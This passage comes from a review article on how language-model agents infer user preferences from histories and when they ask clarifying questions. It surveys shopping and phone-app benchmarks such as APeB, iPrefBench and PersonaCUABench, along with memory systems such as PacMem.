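Using shoppers' histories raises UniSAR's score on vague searches by nearly 12 points, but GPT-5.2's by less than two. Yang, Chen and colleagues conclude that language models fail to extract preferences that the histories contain.

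The comparison with UniSAR supports this less strongly than the size of UniSAR's gain suggests. UniSAR learned from purchases on this platform and relies heavily on user histories, so it has little information to use without one. GPT-5.2 can already match a search to product titles from their wording. With the history, the two models reach almost the same Hit@1, but GPT-5.2 has a much higher Hit@5, at 78.3 per cent against 59.2. Part of UniSAR's larger gain may therefore come from using the history to find matches that GPT-5.2 can already make from the wording.

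The history helps GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B more when the search is precise than when it is vague. If the models used the history to fill in what a request leaves out, it should help most with vague searches. A likely reason is that a model can identify the relevant past purchases only when the kind of product is clear. Identifying the relevant purchases was also the main difficulty in PersonaTrail's counting test.

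A longer history barely changes the scores. On vague searches, GPT-5.2 scored 24.7 per cent when given six past actions and 25.6 per cent when given 60. On a sample of 500 sessions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 24.2 per cent with 60 actions and 23.8 per cent with 240.

Two studies of real Amazon purchases found much the same:

- Chauhan (2026), in *Less is More*, asked four models to predict the next purchase of 50 customers. The average quality score was 0.19 with five past purchases and 0.18 with 50. The score mostly measures shared keywords, and no model ran without a history, so the study shows only that the additional purchases did not help.
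- Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemRerank*, had OpenAI's o4-mini rank 100 products for each search. They scored each ranking by the reciprocal of the purchased product's position, or zero if it fell below tenth place. Multiplied by 100, the average was 6.71 without the purchase history and 7.15 with it. The history helped with electronics (9.08 to 10.05) but not with beauty products (4.33 to 4.25). These scores are low partly because the purchased product was among the 100 in only about a third of searches.

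How well past behaviour predicts a choice also depends on the type of product. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave models the long histories of real Amazon customers and had them rank items. On a measure where 1 is a perfect first choice, GPT-5 scored 0.446 for home and kitchen goods but only 0.146 for books.

### Histories that belong to someone else

A history might improve a model's ranking without revealing anything about the user, for example by showing which products are popular on the platform. To test this, Yang, Chen and colleagues shuffled the histories, apparently between users. On 500 sessions with vague searches, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 24.2 to 21.9 per cent and Qwen3-235B's from 22.7 to 20.5. Both scores were then close to those without any history, as the agents' scores on AdaptArena had been. But each drop is only about 11 sessions, so neither is convincing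 on its own.

A second test gives stronger evidence. The model compared the purchased product with one rejected product at a time and had to identify which one the user bought. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | No history | Another user's history | The user's own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 68.5% | 79.5% |

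The user's own history raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points, while a stranger's history did not help. All three models can evidently learn something about a real person from a noisy record. The claim that language models barely benefit from the history is based on the 1.8-point gain in Hit@1, and it is hard to reconcile with this result.

The two results can both be right. In a list of 14, the purchased product has 13 alternatives. If GPT-5.2 gets 83.1 per cent of comparisons right, it ranks about two of them above the purchase, which comes third on average. Without the history, it ranks about four above the purchase, which comes fifth. The history would then help the model rule out some unsuitable products but seldom help it distinguish the purchase from the closest alternatives, as Hit@1 requires.

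Alternatively, models may make better use of a history when they compare two products than when they rank 14. Yang, Chen and colleagues could check this by ranking the products by how many comparisons each one wins. If the purchased product ranked first much more often than in the ordinary test, the models would have inferred the preference but failed to apply it across a long list.

### Writing the preferences down first

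Agents on Persona2Web and AdaptArena did much better when they received the preferences in words. APeB has no record of the shoppers' true preferences, because nobody asked them what they liked. Yang, Chen and colleagues instead had GPT-5.2 read each search and history, without seeing the products on offer, and write a list of explicit preferences. This list replaced the history in the prompt.

On 500 sessions with vague searches, GPT-4.1-mini scored 23.2 per cent with the history and 24.4 with the list, and Qwen3-235B rose from 22.9 to 24.8. GPT-5.2 scored about the same with both, at 25.4 per cent with the history and 25.3 with the list.

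Stated preferences may still be useful to a shopping agent. The written preferences here are one model's guesses, whereas those in the earlier benchmarks were correct by design. The list may have left out what mattered for this purchase, or GPT-5.2 may have been unable to use it to choose between similar products. Asking some shoppers for their preferences and giving those to the model would distinguish between these explanations.

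Rewriting the search had a similarly small effect. In a method called VQRA, GPT-4.1 uses 20 past actions, mostly from the same category, to make a vague search more specific. In one case, it rewrote "cloves, rosemary for haircare" as "rosemary hair growth oil", and the model then ranked the purchased type of product first. Models that followed the original wording chose raw rosemary and cloves.

Across the eight model configurations, VQRA raised Hit@1 on vague searches by an average of 1.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 2.6). GPT-5.2 rose from 25.6 to 26.4 per cent, and from 24.2 to 26.9 per cent when it could reason for longer. Models that rewrote the search themselves gained about as much, so the improvement does not depend on help from GPT-4.1. The memory system Mem0, tested on a partly different set of models, produced changes of similar size, ranging from a loss of 1.3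 points to a gain of 2.2.

VQRA's rewriting adds no new information about the user, so any gain must come from better use of what the model already had. But the shoppers' own precise searches raised the average by about 12 points, seven times as much as VQRA did. The rest of the gap reflects both preferences the rewriting model failed to infer and wishes the shopper developed only during the session.

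### Easy alternatives make a model look personal

The choice of alternatives affects the scores far more than the user history does. Yang, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on vague searches with products drawn at random from the whole dataset in place of those the user had viewed:

| Model | Random alternatives | Products the user viewed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.9% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.1% | 24.2% |
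| GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 22.7% |
| UniSAR | 81.3% | 25.9% |

If someone searches for a moisturiser and the alternatives include running shoes, rice and a phone charger, a model can identify the purchase from the search alone. When every product is a moisturiser that the shopper considered, the model also needs evidence of whether that shopper cares about size, ingredients or price.

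Random alternatives also exaggerate the differences between models. GPT-5.2 leads Qwen3-235B by 11 points on the easy lists and by 3 on the hard ones. Most of its lead on the easy lists comes from being better at matching a search to a product, so a developer who tested only on those lists would overestimate its advantage in personalisation.

A user's history can still help when the alternatives are difficult. *ReRec* (2026) trained language models specifically for recommendation and included three alternatives that also met the user's request. The trained model still chose better with the user's history than without it. The task was probably easier than APeB's, because APeB included nine or more similar products and ReRec's alternatives had not necessarily attracted the user's attention.

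### Does a purchase reveal a preference?

All of these scores count the purchased product as the right answer. But as with the doctor bookings, a choice also depends on what was on offer, and Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's ranking, stock and other features influence what people buy.

An experiment at the travel site Expedia suggests that ranking may be less of a problem for APeB than for most purchase records. Expedia showed some customers its usual list of hotels and others a list in random order. Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 searches from the experiment in *The Power of Rankings*. In the random lists, customers clicked more often on hotels near the top, but position had no effect on which of the clicked hotels they booked.

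In APeB, the model chooses only among products that the user had viewed. The ranking had its main effect earlier, by influencing which products those were. If shoppers behave like Expedia's customers, their final choice among those products should not depend much on where each one appeared. But choosing a hotel from a list is quite different from buying in a livestream, where a presenter may be urging viewers to order. The ranking also determines which products a shopper never sees, and one of those might have suited them better.

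Price matters too, but it does not explain most choices. Yang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of products with and without their commercial details (price, promotions and delivery). Accuracy was 83.1 per cent with all the details and 81.8 per cent without the commercial ones. With only the commercial details, it fell to 58.2 per cent, not far above chance. Fewer than 1 per cent of the listed products were unavailable or had invalid or incomplete records, so obvious stock problems should be rare. A particular size or colour may have sold out, however.

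More fundamentally, a shopper may have liked several products almost equally. Hit@1 counts a model as wrong if it ranks first a moisturiser nearly identical to the one the shopper bought, even if the shopper would have been just as happy with it. This may be one reason people, too, scored only 40 per cent with the precise search. Asking shoppers after a purchase which other products they would have accepted would show how many of the models' errors are real failures to personalise.

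## Do stronger models infer better, and do they know when to ask?

In the web benchmarks described so far, an agent could not get an answer by asking the user. iPrefBench, a phone-app benchmark that Ning and colleagues published in October 2026, adds a simulated user who replies. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the seven models tested, got 76 per cent of choices right when the answer could be inferred from the user's history, but only 51 per cent when only the user could supply it. The models differed more in how well they handled details they needed to ask about than in how well they inferred preferences.

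### What the history can settle and what only the user knows

Ning and colleagues wrote 130 tasks for one invented person, Jordan Avery, whose data fills 26 mock iPhone apps, including apps for restaurants, flights, groceries, banking and messages. The agent receives screenshots and acts by tapping, typing and swiping. It also receives a log that describes each of Jordan's 3,051 past events, such as a $300 transfer to savings, in a short sentence. The agent can also send Jordan a question. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 plays Jordan, using a hidden profile and hidden details for each task, and is instructed to answer only what the agent asks.

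When a request leaves out a detail, the agent can either infer it from the user's past behaviour or has to ask the user for it. Given "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant from past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests because they depend on the occasion.

Eight reviewers checked where each missing detail should come from. If the history gave weak or mixed evidence for an inferable detail, they changed the history until it supported a clear preference. For ask-only details, they tried to choose a value other than the app's default, so that an agent could not easily succeed by accepting it.

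The average task has about two inferable details and one ask-only detail, but 54 of the 130 tasks have no ask-only details. In 35 tasks, the evidence for a preference is in a different app from the one where the agent has to apply it. For example, Jordan's restaurant ratings in one app may show which restaurant to book in another.

### Results for seven models

An LLM judge checked separately whether the agent performed the required actions and whether it made the right choices. Booking a table at any restaurant counted as an action. A task succeeded only if every action and every choice was correct.

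| Model | Required actions | Inferable choices | Ask-only choices | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% |
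| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which could have biased the scores in its favour. But when Ning and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two judges agreed on 96 per cent of whole-task verdicts.

Stronger models infer better, but the gains are modest. Opus 5 beat Qwen3.8-27B by 14 points on inferable choices and by 22 on ask-only ones. It beat Sonnet 5 by only two points on inferable choices, and its lead of 11 fully successful tasks could be partly chance.

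Opus 5 still got nearly a quarter of the inferable choices wrong, although the evidence was in its input and the reviewers had made sure it was clear. Some of these errors may have occurred because the agent failed to carry out the task, since an agent that never completes a booking cannot make the right choices in it. But execution is probably the smaller problem. Ning and colleagues read all 79 of Sonnet 5's failed runs and found at least one mistake about what the user wanted in 89 per cent of them.

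### Comparing these results with the web tests

iPrefBench and Persona2Web differ too much for Opus 5's 47.7 per cent on the first to show a large advance over the best agents' 13 per cent on the second. Persona2Web's agents had to search the history and work on live websites, whereas iPrefBench puts the whole history in the model's input and uses simulated apps that stay the same from run to run. But iPrefBench also includes details that the model can get only by asking the user, which makes it harder.

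Persona2Web's best results also came from models that Ning and colleagues did not test, GPT-4.1 and o3. Running Opus 5 on Persona2Web, or GPT-4.1 on iPrefBench, would show how much of the difference in results is due to the model. iPrefBench has only one user, Jordan, so a model that happens to infer Jordan's preferences well might do worse with someone else's.

### How often the agents asked, and about what

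Ning and colleagues score an agent's questions by how well they obtain details that the agent can learn only by asking. Recall is the share of these details that the agent asked for. Precision is the share of its requests that obtained a new one. A request lowers precision if the history already contains the answer, the detail is irrelevant, or the agent has already asked for it.

In one task, Jordan says that a friend paid for both their tickets to a show and tells the agent to send the friend Jordan's share. The agent asked which friend, and then how much to send. Both details were ask-only, so its recall and precision were perfect. If it had guessed the amount, its recall would have been one half. Its precision would have been two thirds if it had also asked which app to use, because the history shows how Jordan usually pays friends.

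Opus 5 made 76 requests for information, and 50 of them obtained a detail it needed, a precision of 66 per cent. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 113 details across the benchmark that an agent could obtain only by asking, which gives Opus 5 a recall of 44 per cent (50 of 113). Every other model had a recall of 26 per cent or less. Gemini 3.7 Flash made only 17 requests in 130 tasks, of which 12 were necessary.

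In a separate check, nearly all of the agents' questions were specific and easy to answer, but the agents lacked the ability to recognise when they needed to ask.

Agents sometimes got ask-only details right without asking. Kimi K3 asked for only 16 per cent of them but got 39 per cent right. The two averages weight tasks slightly differently, but that cannot explain such a wide gap. Some defaults and guesses must have matched what Jordan wanted, despite the reviewers' efforts to prevent this. These lucky matches raise the success rate, but a user could not rely on them.

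With a longer history, Qwen3.8-27B asked fewer questions, including fewer necessary ones. It inferred more when it had relevant events to read, and it asked less often about things the log already answered. But it also asked about only 24 necessary details, down from 38, so its recall fell from 33.6 per cent to 21.2 per cent. A longer record offers more material for a plausible guess, which may be why the model asked less often about things the record did not contain.

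### Four ways to get a detail wrong

Ning and colleagues sorted the mistakes in the failed runs of Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B by whether the agent could have inferred the detail or needed to ask for it, and by whether it noticed that the detail was unspecified.

| | Agent did not notice the open detail | Agent noticed it but got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask-only** | Silent default | Silent guess |
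| **Inferable** | Missed inference | Wrong inference |

In one silent default, Jordan wanted a round trip "for a few days coming up", and the agent booked the dates the app had already filled in without considering whether they were right.

When Jordan needed a ride with friends, for example, the agent guessed the size of the group without asking. It noticed that the size mattered, assumed there were at most four people and booked a car for four, but there were five. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning often considered whether to ask, but ended in a guess.

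Ning and colleagues illustrate a missed inference with a run in which Jordan wanted dinner at a Japanese restaurant. Jordan selects a type of seating for every reservation, and usually sits at the bar in an izakaya, a Japanese pub. The agent chose an izakaya but left the seating at "No Preference". It also got two details wrong that it could only have learned by asking. Jordan wanted a table for three at 7.30, but the agent accepted the app's default of two guests and took the first free slot, at 7 pm.

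In the example of a wrong inference, the agent had to infer Jordan's "usual morning workout". It found many morning runs in the log and started to record a run, but Jordan had switched to cycling over the past month, so the correct answer was a ride.

Better reasoning about the evidence would mainly prevent wrong inferences. An agent can avoid silent defaults and missed inferences only if it first considers which choices a task involves. A booking form can help by showing a field for seating or dates, but prefilling that field can make the choice easy to miss.

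### When a habit no longer applies

The workout is one of ten tasks in which a habit has changed. A program that counted activities over the whole history would make the same mistake as the agent, because the runs still outnumber the rides. In PersonaTrail, where preferences never change, counting worked well once the program knew which actions were relevant. When a habit has changed, the agent must also decide how much weight to give recent events.

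A month of cycling could be a lasting change or a summer phase, so a careful assistant might ask Jordan which workout to record. Under iPrefBench's rules, that question would lower the agent's precision because the reviewers classed the answer as inferable. Some of the "unnecessary" questions in the results may therefore be reasonable.

In 11 other tasks, the request contradicts a habit. For example, someone who usually takes cheap rides asks for a premium car for a special trip, and the agent has to follow the request. In both groups of tasks, the models' scores for personal choices were below their overall averages, but their scores for required actions showed no comparable drop. This doesn't prove that agents ignored explicit instructions, because the tasks usually involve other choices too. The groups are also small, so a few unusually hard tasks could lower the scores of all seven models.

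*P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that models have trouble with change. It gave models the synthetic messages and calendar entries of 100 invented people and asked questions about them, without any apps or websites to operate. Inexpensive models scored below 60 per cent on questions about something that had changed over time. In 81 per cent of the answers that were not fully correct, the model left out a required fact about the person's current situation. A stronger model scored 75.5 per cent across all types of question, but earned full credit in all three runs on only 34.7 per cent of the questions. An agent that gets a user's habits right once may therefore get them wrong the next time.

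The last group in iPrefBench consists of 13 tasks in which the usual option is unavailable. The agent should notice this, tell Jordan, and then either choose an acceptable substitute or stop. Ning and colleagues describe three ways in which agents failed:

- One agent looked for a ribeye steak that Costco no longer listed. It ran ten searches, browsed the meat section twice and reached the 50-step limit with an empty cart. Jordan would have accepted a strip steak from another shop.
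- Another found that Jordan's cream-coloured tumbler was unavailable and ordered it in pink without mentioning the change. Jordan would have accepted black.
- A third left the orange chicken out of a weekly grocery order, although Jordan had bought it every time and would have accepted grilled chicken strips.

On average, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in these tasks as in the benchmark as a whole. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents respond better to a visible obstacle than to a gap they have to notice. That is plausible, but these tasks also tend to give agents more to ask about. In all three examples, the acceptable substitute was an ask-only detail, whereas many ordinary tasks have no such details. Better evidence is that every model also got more of the ask-only choices right on these tasks.

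### A separate step for asking questions

The agents' ordinary instructions already told them to ask when a detail mattered and they could not determine it confidently. Ning and colleagues added a separate step before the task. The model read the request and the history, listed the details it could not determine from the history, and wrote one question for each. The table shows the results without this step, then with it.

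| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 39.2% → 53.8% | 26.2% → 35.4% |
| Inferable choices | 74.2% → 73.9% | 62.1% → 66.0% |
| Ask-only choices | 41.5% → 82.0% | 29.4% → 65.0% |
| Recall of questions | 25.7% → 85.0% | 21.2% → 69.0% |
| Precision of questions | 60.4% → 42.5% | 70.6% → 60.9% |

With the extra step, Sonnet 5 did at least as well as the stronger Opus 5 without it. When they had to look, both models could evidently recognise most of the details they could get only by asking. Under the ordinary instructions, they usually started the task without checking for them.

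The new step improved results but also led the models to ask many unnecessary questions, although its instructions warned against them. Sonnet 5's percentages correspond to 48 requests for information without the step and 226 with it. Its unnecessary requests rose from 19 to 130, an average of one per task, while its successful tasks rose by 19, so each additional success came with about six additional unnecessary requests. Qwen3.8-27B, the weaker model, gained 12 successes with 40 additional unnecessary requests, or about three per success, but it also missed more of the details it needed.

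Sonnet 5's score on inferable choices did not improve. Once an agent asks for most of what it cannot know, its remaining failures come largely from errors in inference and execution, which such questions do little to fix.

### Similar results on Android phones

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar gap in April, using simulated Android phones. Its 86 personalised tasks cover four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The agent receives a log of the user's past actions and can question a simulated user, but it never sees the user's profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 11 models, completed 94.4 per cent of the easy tasks and 70.8 per cent of the hard ones when instructions were explicit, but 44.2 per cent of the personalised tasks.

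Asking more questions did not guarantee better results. Sonnet 4.6 asked 0.4 questions per task, while ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and completed only about 30 per cent of the personalised tasks.

Chen and colleagues also classified Sonnet 4.6's failures on these tasks. Their percentages correspond to 48 failures: 32 in which the agent did not ask enough, 13 in which it satisfied only some of the user's preferences, two in which it had trouble operating the phone, and one in which it misidentified a preference.

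The 32 cases classified as too few questions probably include some failures of inference. KnowU-Bench does not record which details an agent could have inferred from the log. If an agent overlooks evidence there and guesses, a reviewer could classify the failure as too few questions, although a better reading of the log would also have prevented it. The single misidentified preference therefore does not show that Sonnet 4.6 infers almost perfectly and only needs to ask more.

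### Newer models on websites

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both newer than Claude Opus 5, on web browser tasks. The agents had no user history, so the results show whether they know when to ask but not how well they infer preferences from past behaviour.

The benchmark takes 74 tasks with complete instructions from earlier benchmarks. A language model rewrites each request as four different people might put it, such as a retired person or someone working to a deadline. The rewritten request may omit details, add conditions or ask to see a draft first. The same model also answers the agent's questions.

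On average, nine models met 68.9 per cent of the requirements with the original requests and 44.1 per cent with the rewritten ones. GPT-6 Astra fell from 67.5 to 43.4 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.8 to 46.6. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 49.6 per cent on the rewritten requests, higher than both. The differences between these models could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the newest models cope better with incomplete requests.

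Omitted details explain only part of the drop in scores. Li, Cao and colleagues examined 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same model's run with the original request. In 60 per cent, the agent acted on something the user had mentioned but got it wrong. In 17 per cent, it lost points only on details the user had never mentioned. In another 11 per cent, the agent stopped because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review, and lost points for not finishing the original task. The agent had served the user correctly in those cases, so the drop overstates how much worse the agents performed.

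GPT-6 Astra asked more questions than any other model, but on information-finding tasks it asked about as often whether or not details were missing. It asked at least one question in 23 per cent of runs with rewritten requests and in 21 per cent with the complete originals. Only 15 per cent of its 158 questions concerned something the user had left out, compared with 27 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 per cent across all nine models. These shares are not directly comparable with iPrefBench's precision, because some of the other questions were confirmations the user had requested.

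Li, Cao and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted. Its score on rewritten requests fell from 43.4 to 42.1 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. But in iPrefBench, adding a step for asking questions raised success by 9 to 15 points.

Differences between the tests could explain this. iPrefBench's extra step prompted a question about every open detail, while GPT-6 Astra was required to ask only one question, which could be about something irrelevant. Omitted details also caused relatively few of the losses in PersonaCUABench, so even perfect questions would have recovered only some of those losses.

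The simulated users probably affect the results too. In iPrefBench, reviewers judged 86 of 89 replies accurate and limited to what the agent had asked. In PersonaCUABench, 78 per cent of replies added details that were not in the task, and 9 per cent contradicted it. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. Real users know better what they want, although they can also change their minds or answer carelessly.

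Li, Cao and colleagues also showed GPT-6 Astra the user's profile, but this did not recover the loss. Their result is consistent with the large gains from written profiles on Persona2Web and AdaptArena, because those profiles stated the preferences that the tasks depended on. The profiles in Li, Cao and colleagues' study mostly describe the person, with attributes such as age, income and experience with technology.

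### When is a question worth asking?

Whether an agent should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how bad a mistake would be compared with an interruption. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a user wants a female doctor. Asking would prevent a mistake one time in ten, so it is worthwhile if a wrong booking is more than ten times as bad for the user as an interruption. If the agent is only 60 per cent sure, asking is worthwhile if a wrong booking is more than two and a half times as bad.

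*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that estimates what the user might mean, weighs the expected benefit of a question against the burden of asking it, and considers whether the user could correct a mistake later. The agent completed more tasks and matched users' preferences better than agents that relied on prompts, and it asked fewer questions. This suggests that an agent can ask for more of what it needs without asking more questions overall. The method still needs to be tested with a long user history, where the agent must also estimate how well past behaviour answers the question.

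How disruptive an interruption is depends on the user and the situation, and a user's tolerance for interruptions may itself be an implicit preference. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, give the example of a user who lets an assistant act alone at work but wants to confirm any message to family. The same user may become stricter after the assistant sends something too early. In their tests, simulated users revealed such preferences only through their reactions to what the agent did. Agents had difficulty departing from their default behaviour even when the correct preference was available.

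## Can better memory or training close the gap?

An agent can ask the user for details missing from the user's history. For preferences the history does reveal, researchers have tried organising the history better and training the backbone model to use it. Both help, but they recover only part of the loss.

### Memory for skills

Researchers first gave web agents memory to make them better at operating websites. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a language model read an agent's successful runs and write down recurring routines, such as searching for a product on Amazon. To make the routines reusable, they told the model to remove task-specific details, so "dry cat food" became "{product-name}". Using these routines, GPT-4 completed 35.5 per cent of tasks on WebArena, compared with 23.5 per cent for the best earlier agent without human-written guidance.

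*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general lessons instead of routines. After each run, the backbone model judges whether the run succeeded and writes up to three lessons, including warnings from failed runs. It is instructed to write lessons that apply beyond the particular website or request. Across three backbone models, the success rate on WebArena rose by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points.

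An agent doesn't need to remember product names on WebArena because the requests include them, but it needs to remember the product when a user asks for "the usual cat food".

Yang and colleagues adapted both systems to PersonaTrail by giving each user a separate memory and labelling every entry with its date and web address. One failure they examined was a request whose planted answer was the blog category "Moloco Ads", which the user had chosen in four past sessions. Agent Workflow Memory turned those sessions into routines for opening the blog and clicking a category, with an empty slot for the category's name. ReasoningBank's lessons referred to "specific product lines" and "the correct article". The agent received entries from the right sessions but could not learn the category from them.

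This cannot be what happens in most tasks, because Qwen3.6-27B with ReasoningBank applied the right preference in 62.5 per cent of single-website tasks, compared with 8.9 per cent without any history. Some lessons must have named the preference, or the attached web addresses must have revealed it, since an address often contains the category. Agent Workflow Memory lost more of the preference information, with a preference score of 40.3 per cent.

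Even so, neither system improved on a simple search of the raw logs. With Qwen3.6-27B, ReasoningBank's success rate was 46.45 per cent, almost the same as the 46.4 per cent for raw search, and Agent Workflow Memory's was 28 per cent.

### How PacMem works

Yang and colleagues designed their own system, PacMem, to keep the details that the other two remove. It prepares the history before any request arrives, then selects from it when the user asks for something:

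1. A language model reads the log and cuts it wherever the user moves on to a different activity.
2. PacMem merges neighbouring pieces that belong together. It merges them automatically if their embeddings have a similarity above 0.75, and otherwise lets a language model decide. Each resulting episode becomes a factual entry with a title, times, page addresses and actions.
3. It links any two factual entries with a similarity above 0.5. Entries linked directly or through others form a cluster, and a language model describes the pattern in each cluster. One such preference entry notes that the user repeatedly searches for concerts by The Weeknd.
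4. When a request arrives, an embedding model picks six candidates of each kind, plus factual entries that match any date in the request. A language model scores the candidates from 0 to 10 and discards those below 5. The agent receives at most three factual and four preference entries.

PacMem therefore does much of the preference inference in advance. The agent receives something like a short user profile, although a model wrote it and it may contain mistakes. In the error analysis, entries with wrong content accounted for at most 2 per cent of failures, although the clustering looks like a weak point because a chain of loosely similar episodes could join unrelated habits.

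### What PacMem gains on PersonaTrail

PacMem had a higher success rate than ReasoningBank with all six backbone models. The table shows the results for preference tasks:

| Backbone model | One website: ReasoningBank → PacMem | Several websites: ReasoningBank → PacMem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.69% → 62.73% | 9.44% → 19.29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.88% → 60.03% | 9.19% → 22.56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25.98% → 58.93% | 1.91% → 26.37% |
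| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.45% → 53.61% | 13.73% → 25.41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.66% → 41.48% | 0.39% → 11.00% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16.67% → 21.60% | 0.39% → 5.56% |

Qwen's seven-point gain is more reliable than Haiku's. To save money, Yang and colleagues ran the Claude, Gemini and GPT models on a quarter of the tasks. Many of Haiku's percentages are exact multiples of 1/31, so some of its scores may come from as few as 31 tasks. Its gain could therefore be due to chance. Qwen attempted all 765 single-website preference tasks. Over three runs, it averaged 54.2 per cent with PacMem and 46.0 per cent with ReasoningBank.

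A comparison with the agents that received the relevant raw sessions shows how much room for improvement remains:

| Tasks and model | Search of raw logs | PacMem | Relevant raw sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One website, Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 53.6% | 84.5% |
| One website, Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Several websites, Qwen3.6-27B | 10.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Several websites, Gemini 3 Flash | 7.9% | 22.6% | 20.4% |

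On single-website tasks, PacMem recovers about a fifth of what Qwen loses by having to search, and about two fifths of what Gemini loses. On tasks that span several websites, it does about as well as giving the agent the relevant raw sessions, but three quarters of the tasks still fail. Qwen applied the right preferences in 76 per cent of these tasks but reached a suitable final page in only 45 per cent. Better memory alone would do little to help it reach a suitable page more often.

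PacMem helps most when the user wants to find a past page again. On single-website versions of these tasks, Qwen succeeded 64.8 per cent of the time with PacMem, 39.6 per cent with ReasoningBank and 61.3 per cent with the right raw session. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how a memory represents the history, and that retrieval matters less. Their conclusion fits these tasks, where a factual entry gives the final address directly. On single-website preference tasks, however, the raw sessions worked better than PacMem's entries, so retrieval evidently matters a lot there.

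PacMem also improves results on Persona2Web. When it replaced the benchmark's own pre-execution scheme, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 10.8 to 16.2 per cent and Qwen3.6-27B's from 7.1 to 13.3 per cent. Personalisation and intent scores rose too. If the test used all 150 level 2 requests, each gain in success is only eight or nine tasks, but both models improved by a similar amount.

### Which parts of the memory matter

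Yang and colleagues removed each kind of entry in turn. The table gives success on preference tasks, with single-website and multi-website tasks combined:

| What the agent receives | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and preference entries | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| Factual entries only | 37.5% | 37.3% |
| Preference entries only | 36.5% | 36.0% |
| Raw history | 29.6% | 28.4% |

Factual entries help the agent with these tasks at least as much as preference entries do. One likely reason is that the factual entries contain page addresses, which lead the agent to the right site and sometimes straight to the right category.

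With Gemini 3 Flash, MemoryOS, a memory system for chat assistants, achieved a slightly higher preference score than PacMem (71.7 against 69.3 per cent) but a much lower success rate (41.5 against 60.0 per cent). Yang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to turn preferences into navigation steps. The scores suggest a narrower cause, that the memory did not reliably retain which websites the user usually visits. The agent visited the user's usual website in only 43.4 per cent of tasks, and a task cannot succeed without that visit, so the agent succeeded in nearly every task where it went to the right site.

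A written summary of the user did not solve the problem either. When Qwen read the whole history once and extracted a profile, it succeeded in 42.1 per cent of single-website tasks, a lower rate than with a search of the raw logs. Such a profile can contain mistakes and leave things out, as can the model-written preference lists in APeB.

All the systems, including PacMem, did worse as the number of past sessions grew. Agent Workflow Memory had the steepest reported fall, dropping from 34.2 to 4.0 per cent on finding past pages. PacMem kept its lead over the other two, although PersonaTrail's histories are short. Retrieving more entries did not reliably help, because beyond a certain number the irrelevant ones lowered success.

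### Failures with the right memory

Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether the entries retrieved in PacMem's failed runs had been good enough for the task. The entries were judged good enough in 62 to 96 per cent of failures, depending on the backbone model and the kind of task. Yang and colleagues call these cases navigation failures.

An agent can fail because it does not apply a known preference or because it cannot find its way through the site. In one run, the agent's memory recorded that the user follows The Weeknd, but the agent opened the page of a concert by Lee Seung Yoon, even though it had no trouble operating the site. In another, the agent had the exact address of a past flight search to London, yet it wandered through menus until it ran out of steps on the airline's homepage. The weaker open models often got stuck in this way, and between 52 and 91 per cent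 of their failures involved reaching the step limit.

The judge may also have overrated the memory. On single-website preference tasks, with the same websites and backbone, Qwen failed 46.4 per cent of the time with PacMem but only 15.5 per cent with the relevant raw sessions. Better information could therefore have prevented about two thirds of those failures. That fits the judge's verdicts only if nearly all of Qwen's memory failures occurred on single-website tasks. Otherwise, some entries that the judge rated adequate were less useful to the agent than the raw sessions. Rerunning the failures in which the memory was rated adequate, this time with the raw sessions, would show which explanation is right.

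### Memory built from real phone records

PersonaTrail's users are invented and perfectly consistent. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on records collected over two months from 91 real Android users, though it covered phone apps rather than web navigation. Annotators found 775 tasks in which the user's earlier behaviour supported a preference, and chose a vague version of each instruction that left the preference out.

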